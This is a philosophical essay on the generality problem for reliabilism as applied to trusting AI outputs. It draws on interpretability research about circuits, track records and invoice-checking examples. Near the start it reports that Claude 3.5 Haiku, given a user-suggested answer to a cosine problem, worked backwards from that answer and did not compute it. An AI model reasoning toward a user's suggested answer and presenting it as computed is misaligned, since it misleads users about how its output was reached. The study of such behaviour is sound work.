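In one sense, an AI system follows the same steps for every input. A simple network with fixed weights, for example, does the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever picture it receives. But in that sense a laptop also follows one procedure for everything it does, fetching instructions and carrying them out, and we wouldn't judge its spreadsheets by its record at chess.

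The steps that explain a model's answers can differ while its weights stay the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, but when asked for a cosine, it worked backwards from the user's answer. Under Lyons's rule, these outputs would probably belong to different types, so the rule does not clearly support the broad type that the argument depends on.

One could instead define the type by what the user does, since she reads and believes the output the same way whichever circuit ran. That may be the right way to judge whether she is justified. But a hospital choosing a model wants to know how likely the next output is to be correct, and that depends on what happens in the network.

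Local ranges are still useful, because the mechanism view also needs a range D. The disagreement is over whether similar inputs are enough on their own to identify a process type. Input similarity can mislead in both directions. Haiku handled two nearly identical cosine problems differently when the user suggested an answer in one of them, yet the same addition feature was active for inputs as different as astronomical measurements and accounts. Someone who measures similarity could add "the user suggested an answer" to the list of things to compare, but would first have to find out that it matters.

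### What the user has to go on

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that a process type consists of a content and the evidence for it. Smith's belief belongs to the type "believing that there is a maple nearby because something looks like a maple". Her shoes are irrelevant because she didn't base the belief on them. For someone who relies on a model, the type is "believing p because the model outputs p", which doesn't include the model's circuits.

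Comesaña's types give sensible results for two people who know different amounts. A manager who sees only "approved" can rely on the overall figure of 99.5%. A clerk who also sees that the invoice mixes two currencies should use 96%. Both are responding to the same output, so the types classify the beliefs of the model's users rather than what the model does.

Matheson raised a problem for this proposal in 2015. Some contents are always true, such as the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A belief in that law belongs to a perfectly reliable type whatever evidence it is based on, since no belief of that type is ever false. Likewise, if someone believes that 15 × 18 = 270 because of a tea-leaf reading, their belief belongs to a perfectly reliable type, since every belief with that content and that evidence is true.

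A later version of the theory, which concerns knowledge, requires the process to be reliable with the exact content and evidence, and also with progressively wider groups of similar ones. Someone who can recognise one shade of red but gets every other colour wrong would fail with the wider groups. So would the reader of tea leaves, once we ask her about 15 × 19. This is an improvement, but it depends on a measure of similarity between contents, and so far the theory includes only suggestions about what that measure might be.

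### The categories that people ordinarily use

Perhaps we don't need a rule for classifying ways of forming beliefs, because people already agree on how to classify them. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, and Martin Jönsson both take this approach. In Jönsson's version, a belief's justification depends on the type that the person judging it has in mind, or would have in mind if she thought about it, and on how reliable she thinks that type is.

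Olsson proposes an experiment to address the dispute. Two groups watch about twenty film clips in which someone comes to believe something. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether the person formed it in a reliable way. On his reading, Conee and Feldman would expect the first group to agree in clear cases and the second to give scattered answers, because each person could be thinking of a different type. If the two groups' answers matched, ordinary people would be choosing types consistently, even though no philosopher can state the rule they follow. Jönsson tested how people classify belief-forming processes and found that they use the same broad verbs, such as "see", "hear" and "speculate", and rarely mention more specific conditions.

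That is good evidence about what people mean, but it helps less with machines. If the manager is asked why she believes an invoice is correct, she will probably say that the AI checked it, and she would say the same about a child's dose. Her category gives 99.5% in both cases. Olsson might not mind, since he points out that reliabilists usually offer an analysis of justification rather than a method for settling particular cases, but the hospital needs such a method.

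### Letting the statistics decide

Beebe's statistical clause, which he added to his three conditions, looks like such a method. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if it changes the success rate:

P(correct | T and F) ≠ P(correct | T)

For the invoices, mixed currencies are relevant because they lower the success rate from 99.5% to 96%. Tuesdays are irrelevant, assuming the model does equally well every day of the week. Beebe's rule is to keep dividing the outputs until no further division changes the rate. The right type for an output is the broadest group that contains it and cannot be divided this way, which he calls objectively homogeneous. The success rates, rather than the theorist, determine which features matter.

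Dutant and Olsson showed in 2013 that this rule makes reliability useless. Their proof is short:

1. Take any type that has produced both correct and incorrect outputs. Let T+ be the group of all its correct outputs and T− the group of all its incorrect ones.
2. The success rate in T+ is 100%, and it is also 100% in every part of T+. No division changes the rate, so T+ is homogeneous.
3. Any group that mixes correct and incorrect outputs has a rate between 0% and 100%. Separating the two changes the rate, so a mixed group is never homogeneous.
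4. The broadest homogeneous group that contains a given correct output is therefore T+. By the same reasoning, the broadest one that contains an incorrect output is T−.

Every correct output then comes from a perfectly reliable type, and every incorrect output from a perfectly unreliable one. In Dutant and Olsson's words, "reliability collapses into truth". The model's outputs for the 10,000 invoices split into one type of 9,950 outputs with a rate of 100% and another of 50 outputs with a rate of 0%. Somebody can find out which type the next output belongs to only by checking whether it is correct, and after that they no longer need the record.

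Lyons's example of a man who adds when he should multiply shows how this happens by small steps. With positive whole numbers, adding gives the right product only for 2 × 2.

| Numbers he might multiply | Possible pairs | Right by adding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 5 | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Only 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

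Each restriction raises the rate, so Beebe's rule gives no reason to stop before the last row. The man's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 then counts as perfectly justified. Lyons keeps all the pairs together because the man uses one algorithm for all of them. A local range also gives a sensible result if it includes some neighbouring numbers. If it includes 1 and 3, for example, the man is right 11% of the time.

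Banning groups defined by whether their outputs are correct isn't enough, because Dutant and Olsson found other features that separate correct outputs from incorrect ones nearly as well. One is "happening near DNA of a kind found only in maples". This feature isn't defined by whether Smith's belief is true, and it has nothing to do with how well she judges trees, but it is an excellent predictor of whether she is right that there is a maple nearby. Dutant and Olsson also considered counting only large differences in the success rate, but this led to a similar collapse.

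Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, tries to repair the rule by limiting which groups are allowed. A smaller group counts only if its members solve a narrower problem, use a more specific procedure or run on a more specific kind of system than the larger group. Kampa therefore excludes "on a Wednesday" and "the ones that turned out to be correct", which meet none of these conditions.

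The repair then seems to exclude too much. Suppose Smith sees a duck on a clear day and Jones sees one in fog. Smith's belief is better justified, but both are solving the problem of identifying a bird by sight. Kampa replies that a problem is partly defined by its inputs. Clear views are a subset of all views, so identifying a duck from a clear view is a narrower problem and can be its own type.

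This reply appears to bring back the collapse. If a smaller set of inputs makes a narrower problem, then multiplying 2 by 2 is a narrower problem than multiplying in general, and adding solves it every time. The difficulty is just as serious for a network with fixed weights and no random choices, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. The 9,950 invoices that it checked correctly are a set of inputs, so "checking one of these" would be a permitted type with a success rate of 100%. Kampa suggests that inputs need be distinguished no more finely than by the concepts a person applies to what she sees, but anyone who can add has the concept of 2. The reply still needs a rule for which inputs belong to one problem. Lyons's test of unitariness is such a rule, but applying it requires knowledge of the mechanism.

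Statistics are still useful in practice. An analyst can use only features she knows before anyone checks the output, and can test each pattern on new cases. That is how a company would discover that mixed currencies cause trouble. But the analyst can't use every feature she knows, because just 14 yes-or-no features divide invoices into 16,384 possible groups, more than the number of invoices in the record. She has to choose which features are worth testing, and she can't do that from the counts alone.

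### Trust without transparency

Computational reliabilism relies on more than success rates. *Grounds for trust*, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, names four sources of reliability outside the computation itself:

- Verification and validation, which check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result.
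- The history of methods that have worked or failed.
- The knowledge of experts.

One of its examples compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other simulated whole populations and the travel between them. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5–10% on how many people it would affect. Their agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing, and nobody had to follow either computation from beginning to end to establish it.

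*Beyond transparency* extends the theory to machine learning and argues that looking inside a system may not justify believing its output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently learned a real pattern in the photographs. But criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connected faces with either, so someone could trace exactly which calculations produced the output "criminal" and still have no reason to believe it.

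This is a good objection to the view that a mechanism justifies an output by itself, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant to the choice of type. The network's track record was good evidence that it could separate those two sets of photographs, but people mistook it for evidence that the network could detect criminals. *Beyond transparency* concedes in a footnote that a method for explaining the network might show that it ignored whatever was scientifically relevant. This discovery would help people see which ability the track record was evidence of.

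Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) lists three difficulties for the theory. The first concerns how the methods and people behind a system can make its outputs trustworthy. Durán's own work leaves much of this open. *Grounds for trust* requires the methods of checking to be reliable too, but can't establish where this chain of checks ends. *Beyond transparency* doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting indicators.

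Alvarado's second challenge is that an artefact's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability. For example, people can trust a kitchen scale with an ingredient they have never weighed before because they know how the spring works. A thousand correct weighings of flour would be a much weaker reason to trust it with medicine if the scale might contain a separate device for weighing medicine.

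The third challenge is opacity about errors. Other critics have raised a related worry about mistakes too rare to affect the success rate but bad enough that they should end our trust in the system. A classifier that calls a school bus an ostrich after a tiny change to the picture might be an example. One defence of computational reliabilism adds conditions meant to prevent such errors.

### An input unlike any in the record

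All these views have trouble with the child's prescription, because the model's record consists entirely of invoices. To use a local range, somebody has to measure how far the prescription is from them. One measure in the literature, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used in 2017, adds up the differences between two inputs and adjusts each one for how much that variable usually varies:

distance(x, x′) = sum over all variables k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

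MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, a measure of its typical spread in the data. If invoice totals have a MAD of £400, two invoices that differ by £200 are 0.5 apart on that variable. A variable that is 1 for medical cases and 0 for all others would be 0 for every invoice in the record, so its MAD would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Someone could replace the zero with another number. A small one would put the prescription far from every invoice, while a large one would put it close to any invoice with similar arithmetic. The record contains no medical cases, so it gives no basis for choosing the number.

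Beebe's rule has the same gap, because without any checked prescriptions nobody can tell whether the success rate is different for medical outputs. On Comesaña's view, the exact type "believing that this dose is right, based on the model's output" has no checked members either, while the wider type "believing that a figure is right, based on the model's output" has thousands of checked members.

Computational reliabilism gives the most practical advice. *Grounds for trust* warns that a method with a good history in one field can be unreliable in a completely different one. *Beyond transparency* reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States but matched local doctors' best diagnoses in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. A hospital following this advice would test the model on prescriptions before using it.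 If it checked a random sample of 300 and found no errors, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on prescriptions like those was no more than about 1%.

Testing the system on prescriptions would create a new record, and the hospital would have to pay for it. The 10,000 invoices would reduce the testing needed only if someone judged that prescriptions were similar enough to invoices. A pharmacist might think that multiplying 15 by 18 is the same task wherever it comes up, while a more cautious colleague might think that success with invoices is no guide to children's doses. Neither could prove the other wrong from the invoices alone.

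## The objection that the choice of type returns inside the network

The mechanism view may only move the generality problem inside the network, because any two runs of a network are alike under some descriptions and different under others. The pharmacist and her colleague might look inside the model to settle their disagreement. If it multiplies 15 by 18 for a prescription in the same way as it multiplies prices by quantities for an invoice, the pharmacist seems to be right, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "the same way".

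### Many scientific kinds for one event

Conee and Feldman raised this objection against Alston, who hoped that psychology would identify one real process type for each belief. They point out that several sciences have laws covering the same event. When a woman recognises a face, the process she undergoes belongs to several types: electrochemical, organic, perceptual, visual and face-recognition. All are respectable scientific kinds, and they differ in reliability.

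Psychology alone doesn't supply a single type either. Suppose Smith recognised the maple by the shape of its leaves. She has a disposition to believe "maple" when she sees exactly that shape, a wider one to believe it when she sees any similar shape, and a still wider one to sort trees into maples, oaks and elms by their shapes. She exercises all three when she forms the belief. Conee and Feldman compare her case to a pot of water boiling at sea level. Water is boiling at sea-level pressure, water is boiling, and a liquid is boiling. No physicist would say that only one of these is happening.

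Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help. In another example, Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six (his "tree number") and gets nine. He concludes the tree is an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, a process of this narrow type never produces a false belief, so Jones counts as being as reliable as a botanist.

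Conee and Feldman also foresaw, in a footnote, that the word "mechanism" would raise the same problem. If someone judges what she sees by black-and-white contrast alone, the mechanism could be her whole visual system, the part of it that is sensitive to such contrast, or only as much of that part as is active.

### Where a mechanism begins and ends

Neuroscientists sometimes seem to settle such questions by studying the brain. They once treated memory as a single kind of thing, but they split the category after studies of brain damage showed that memory for facts and events depends on different structures from memory for skills. Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, describes the rule behind this practice: if two distinct mechanisms produce what looked like one kind of thing, there are really two kinds. Lyons's test for separate algorithms is similar.

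The philosopher Carl Craver has questioned how far this rule applies. In *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (2004), he explored some of its limits, with memory as one of the examples. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he argues that convention "partly but ineliminably" determines which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

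In Sullivan's account of the argument, no two people have the same hippocampus, a structure that memory for facts depends on. Hippocampi differ in shape, number of cells, connections and chemistry. If every difference counted, there would be as many kinds of memory as people, but if researchers ignored too many, they would miss real subtypes. Researchers therefore decide which differences matter by choosing a level of detail that suits what they want to explain, predict or change.

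A network with fixed weights avoids some of this variety because it is the same object every time it runs. But its activity changes with every input, so researchers still have to decide which differences in activity to ignore.

Sullivan's main example shows how easily researchers can make this decision without noticing. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons, which researchers produce by electrical stimulation. In experiments published in 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo treated their results as one phenomenon despite differences between animals, electrodes and times of day. Other laboratories later used other patterns of stimulation and gave their results the same name. At least one enzyme responds differently to different patterns, so the laboratories may have been studying several mechanisms.

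An interpretability researcher does something similar when she writes a set of prompts and calls them one task. Kaiser points out that in biology we pick out the components of a mechanism by their role in a single behaviour, but the parts of an organism by everything they characteristically do. Similarly, an attention head is part of the network whatever the network is doing, but it belongs to a circuit only relative to some task. So before looking for a circuit, the researcher has to decide whether the task is checking invoices, checking multiplications or checking figures of any kind. Those are some of the types that the mechanism view was meant to choose between. If experiments turn up two circuits where she expected one, she can revise the task, but then she needs a standard for when circuits differ enough to count as two.

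Philosophers who study mechanisms have proposed such standards, but Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, finds them too weak. Textbooks explain how a neuron releases chemical signals by describing its receptors, channels and ions. Someone could instead divide the neuron into four lengths and truthfully say that each changes the state of the next, or describe every atom. Both alternatives give organised parts and real causes, but neither is a good explanation. Philosophers reply that an explanation should divide a system "at its joints" and at the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues that they haven't shown how to identify either. Someone could likewise divide the 12 layers of GPT-2 small into four blocks of three and truthfully say that each block affects the next. On that description, every output of the model comes from the same mechanism.

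### One run of the model, described five ways

A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to its scores for the next token. Suppose the invoice model approves or rejects a total in a single word, so that one pass decides the outcome. Suppose researchers also find that mechanism A, which computes the sum, used a second set of heads on 1,000 of its 9,000 invoices, and that one group of neurons was active on 100 of those 1,000. On the next invoice, the model uses A, the second set of heads and that group of neurons.

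| Description of the run | Earlier outputs that fit it | Errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of the whole model | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| An abstract algorithm: compute the sum and compare | 9,000 | 9 | 99.9% |
| That algorithm, performed by the second set of components | 1,000 | 6 | 99.4% |
| Those components, with that group of neurons active | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| The exact activity of every neuron | 0 | None | None |

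Every description is true of the same run, and every success rate comes from the same record.

Williams and colleagues think researchers should expect several good descriptions of the same network. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find more or fewer features depending on how the experimenter sets them up, and one broad feature may split into several narrow ones. Researchers often regard this as a flaw because they assume the network has one true set of parts. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things, which biologists study at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one.

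Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activity it predicts at each layer matches the network's activity over some range of inputs. This standard would exclude an explanation that predicts the right outputs through the wrong steps. But a complete list of the network's activity would match perfectly, so matching alone favours the most detailed explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain, but people still seem to have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

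### The same algorithm in different parts

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information:

- The computational level is what problem the machine solves, and why.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other.
- The implementation level is what physically carries out the steps. For a neural network, this is the multiplication of large tables of numbers on computer chips.

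The mechanism view requires two outputs to come from the same steps, performed by the same components, but outputs can match in one respect and differ in the other.

In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup name movers perform the same step as the name movers they replace. If only the algorithm matters, the model's earlier successes still count in favour of answers that depend on the backups. Those answers must be judged on their own track record if the components matter too.

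The same question comes up when a company retrains its model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond: what they do, where they are, when they develop in training, how they interact with other parts, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of a small model called Pythia, comparing nine versions of each size trained from different random weights. These heads developed at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. Whether two versions have the same mechanism could therefore depend on whether we compare when the heads develop or where they are.

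Two runs can also use the same components in different ways. Suppose a model has a head that copies a number from elsewhere in the text and an MLP block that compares two numbers. In one run, the head copies the total from the purchase order, and the block compares it with the total on the invoice. In another run, the total appears twice on the invoice, and the head copies the second one. The block then compares the invoice total with itself, so the model would approve any figure. We'd miss this difference if we sorted outputs only by which components were active.

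### Choosing the grain to fit the verdict

Suppose a company lets the model approve invoices unsupervised if its success rate is at least 99.7%. Two people can describe the next output truthfully, count correctly, and still report different rates. A manager who wants to save money describes the output by its algorithm and reports 99.9%, while an auditor who distrusts the model describes it by its neurons and reports 97%.

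Let g be the grain and T_g the type that an output belongs to at that grain. If someone chooses g because R(T_g, D) falls on the side of 99.7% that she expected, the figure doesn't support her expectation, because she would have chosen another grain and found a figure to match if she had expected the opposite. Lyons likewise calls explanations "worthless" when philosophers decide whether a belief is justified, pick a type with a suitable reliability, and then cite that type as the explanation.

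Getting the right verdicts doesn't make this procedure any better. Frederick Schmitt proposed several constraints on process types and weighed them differently in different cases. Conee and Feldman reply that someone with enough freedom to change the weights could get acceptable verdicts from how much energy the process used and how far its external cause was from the centre of the earth.

Honest researchers can make the same mistake. Someone who expects the model to be good at arithmetic may keep subdividing a group with surprisingly many errors until she can attribute the errors to one subgroup, but leave a group intact if its error rate is what she expected. She can defend each division on its own, but her expectation determines when she stops dividing.

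### Whether damage reveals a lowest level

Lyons thinks two limits stop theorists from dividing processes ever more finely. The first is unitariness, which separates two abilities only if damage could destroy one and spare the other. The second is the requirement that processing parameters appear in laws. These limits answer the example of Smith's maple well. If no damage could remove her response to one leaf shape and leave her response to similar shapes, the narrow dispositions aren't separate algorithms.

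But Lyons doesn't think that psychology's kinds are more natural than those of neuroscience or chemistry. He says he chooses psychology because of what epistemologists want to know. He adds that psychology's types depend partly on the level of detail at which a theory treats differences as less important than similarities, which is close to Craver's point about mechanisms. Psychologists at least agree on many of these questions, whereas no science of language models is comparably settled. Lyons also admits that he can't fully guarantee that psychology won't supply too many laws or too few.

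Memorised facts raise another difficulty. If a network multiplied by looking up each product in a stored table, researchers could destroy the entry for 7 × 8 and leave the others intact. By the test of unitariness, each entry then seems to be a separate mechanism, whose answers are either always right or always wrong. This may be the correct result, since a pupil who remembers 6 × 7 can forget 7 × 8. But thousands of correct products would then give us no evidence about an unchecked entry. Even if the test gives a lowest level, a record of types at that level could be nearly useless.

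### Letting the purpose choose

Williams and colleagues would not object to the influence of human purposes. They think we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does, and that different divisions may suit different jobs. For a hospital that relies on a track record, the job is to predict errors.

This avoids one of Conee and Feldman's objections to Mark Heller, who thought that a speaker's context selects the process type. They reply that when Jones remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may not be thinking about belief-forming processes at all, so his context doesn't select one. A hospital deciding whether to use a model is thinking about such processes. They also warn that a speaker may have the wrong process in mind. Jones might suppose that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light,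 when she recognised its song. A purpose should therefore select only among true descriptions of what the network did.

The hospital could compare grains by estimating success rates from half of the record and checking how well they predict errors in the other half. Very fine types tend to predict badly because they have so few members. The group of 100 outputs with 3 errors has a success rate of 97%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. If all three errors fell in the first half, the estimate would be 94%, and the second half would show 100%. Very broad types predict badly because they mix outputs with different error rates, as the type behind the overall figure of 99.5% does. The best grain will often be somewhere in between, and it depends on the results of this test rather than on the manager's or the auditor's choice.

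The objector is right, though, that the best grain for prediction depends on the size of the record. With a million similar invoices, the group of 100 would grow to about 10,000 and might become the best type, even though the network had not changed. An engineer can accept this, but a philosopher who wants a fact about which type makes a belief justified cannot.

Circuits also now have to be weighed against everything else that might predict errors. If the currency of an invoice predicted them better than the circuit did, the hospital's purpose would favour sorting by currency. The mechanism view would then depend on circuits usually being the better predictor, and its supporters would need evidence for that.

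### Fixing the grain beforehand

A company could fix the grain in advance, as Lyons does with the ranges of processing parameters. Before anyone counted errors, it could commit to sorting outputs by component, name the method for finding circuits, and decide how many attention heads two circuits must share to count as the same. Nobody could then choose the grain to suit a particular output, which meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled rule.

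Choosing the rule in advance doesn't meet Conee and Feldman's demand for defensible verdicts. They note that any rule that gives each process one type produces some version of reliabilism, but they call most of these versions "preposterous". A company could announce in advance that it would sort outputs by whether the number of active neurons was odd or even. The rule wouldn't be fitted to the results, but the groups would be worthless. And three honest teams that committed to typing processes by algorithm, component and neuron respectively would report success rates of 99.9%, 99.4% and 97% for the same next invoice.

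Committing in advance works better when combined with the test of prediction. The company could use one part of the record to choose a grain, fix it, and then count the errors in the rest. Sometimes it could avoid the choice, as when a job required a success rate of only 90% and every description in the table that had a record would be good enough. If the job required 99.7%, the model would pass if the company sorted outputs by algorithm and fail if it sorted them by component, so the company would have to defend its choice on grounds other than the resulting success rate.

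## Whether two outputs can be shown to share a mechanism

Even if the company has fixed a grain and a method for finding circuits, it still has to find out whether the mechanism that checked the invoices also checks the dose. It can make a lumping error, treating two mechanisms as one, or a splitting error, treating one mechanism as two.

Treating two mechanisms as one is the more dangerous error for the hospital. If mechanism B checks the dose by guessing whether it is plausible, and researchers mistake B for A, the hospital will expect about one error in 1,000 outputs, although B made 41 in 1,000 even on invoices. The opposite error, treating one mechanism as several, wastes evidence. If researchers wrongly divided A's 9,000 invoices among 30 mechanisms, each would have only 300, too few to show that an error rate is much below 1%.

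The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the parts they share. The usual measure divides the number of parts that are in both circuits by the number that are in either:

overlap(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Identical circuits have an overlap of 1. Two circuits of 100 parts each that share 50 have 150 distinct parts between them, so their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The company could sort its record by this figure alone if circuits always had a high overlap when their outputs came from the same mechanism and a low overlap when they didn't.

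### Components that recur in every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested whether circuits recur across examples of a task and whether they are specific to it. They used five models with two to four billion weights and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the missing-name task and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with components and once with neurons.

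| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is ablated instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same components recur across different tasks as well as across examples of one task. For instance, ablating another task's circuit damaged addition almost as much as one would expect from ablating the circuit found for addition. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker that opens the text. Sorting outputs by these components would group addition problems with science questions.

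Neurons have the opposite problem. The circuits for two sums share so few neurons that a strict rule would put nearly every sum in its own type. The overlap may be low because the network uses different neurons for each sum, or because attribution scores for single examples are noisy. Ablating the few neurons that do recur damages their own task far more than other tasks, except in the missing-name task, where accuracy didn't change. Replacing neurons with features made little difference when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in one Gemma model. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and recurred only slightly more often.

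Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this reduced performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. But ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks, so arithmetic may be easier to isolate than most abilities.

The choice of search method also affects overlap. Li and Subramani scored components with EAP-IG and with a second method that measures sensitivity differently. The overlap was only 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. If one team studied the invoices and another studied the doses with a different method, they could find circuits that overlap little even if the model did both jobs the same way.

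Comparing neurons gives clearer results when researchers look for the most important ones over a whole task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people. For each task, they picked the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% if they were in the same domain and 3.0% if they weren't.

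Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on an altered version of the problem, and measured the effect on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The models therefore seem to handle grammar and arithmetic with largely separate neurons. But these domains are too broad for a track record. Formal reasoning includes addition, logic and computer code. If replacing the activity of some neurons affects two of these tasks, that shows only that both depend on some of the same neurons, which might do a single step in each.

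### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

Faithfulness doesn't protect researchers from lumping either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed tasks to see what a standard search would find. They measured faithfulness as follows:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and "nothing" is the network with every part ablated. A circuit that matches the whole network scores 1. The score can be negative if m is lower for the circuit than for the fully ablated network.

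One of their mixtures combined addition with a memory task, in which the text puts several objects in labelled boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, while a circuit for the boxes scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. This suggests two mechanisms. But when the researchers searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Like the separate circuits, it contained 5% of the model's edges (connections between components). Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms in one circuit, and the researchers could not have told this from its high faithfulness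 alone.

The same thing could easily happen with the invoices. A search over all 10,000 would probably find a faithful circuit that contained both A and B, because the usual procedure doesn't include a check on whether the examples belong together. Researchers average the scores over all the examples before they choose the edges.

Rai and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter while keeping the task the same. They then carried out a transfer test on 136 pairs of variants in three models, checking whether the circuit for one variant stayed faithful on the other. For variants i and j, the measure is

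shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is a set of test inputs for variant j. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test inputs.

| Result of the transfer test | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 |
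| Neither circuit transfers | 7 |

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence that a model can do one task by two mechanisms. The shortfalls can be large. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object mentioned scored 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A person reading the prompts would probably describe both tasks as remembering what is in a box.

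The 86 mixed results are harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, as a method for adding three numbers includes a method for adding two, or the two mechanisms might share some of their parts. Both variants might also use the same mechanism, with one search missing edges that matter more for the other variant. The researchers estimated noise by resampling the test inputs, so their estimate doesn't include the differences that arise when a circuit is extracted a second time.

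### The same heads carrying different signals

Two circuits can also consist of the same components and still work differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the missing-name task. To find out why each attention head attended where it did, they looked for signals, small pieces of activity that earlier components had added to the running totals and without which the head's attention would fall below a threshold.

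The circuits fell into groups according to how the prompt was written. The groups depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on finer details of the wording in a small Pythia model. Heads with the same general role received different signals in different groups, which a list of the heads would not show. Franco and colleagues interpret these differences as different ways of identifying the missing name. When they gave the models the task in four languages, the components were again largely the same, but many signals were specific to one language, and related languages had more similar circuits.

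The model does not necessarily have one mechanism per group of prompts. The method traces what causes attention, and Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one group could substitute for a circuit from another. Their automatic labels also met a basic statistical test for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in a larger Gemma model, so for many signals it is still unknown what information the head received.

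### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues show how easily the usual methods lead to splitting. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a simple copying task. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words that ended by repeating its first five words, and the model had to supply the word that had followed them the first time. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth set drew on all four bands. They extracted three circuits for each set in each model, 75 in total, by removing edges one at a time and leaving out those whose removal hardly affected the output.

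Nearly all the difference between circuits from different word bands came from repeating the search, although the circuits had seemed specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits extracted twice from the same band, using new prompts each time, had an overlap of only 0.39. The repeated circuits also worked equally well, since a circuit from one sample of a band kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on another sample of the same band.

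They then tested what the apparently specialised edges did. They started with the edges found for all five sets, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain averaged 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and 73 points on the other sets. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by 1 point. So edges that appeared only in the circuits for rarer words were nearly as useful for common words. In the smallest model, which was bad at the task, the gain on other sets was 81% of the gain on the original band. In the other four models, it was 93% to 97%.

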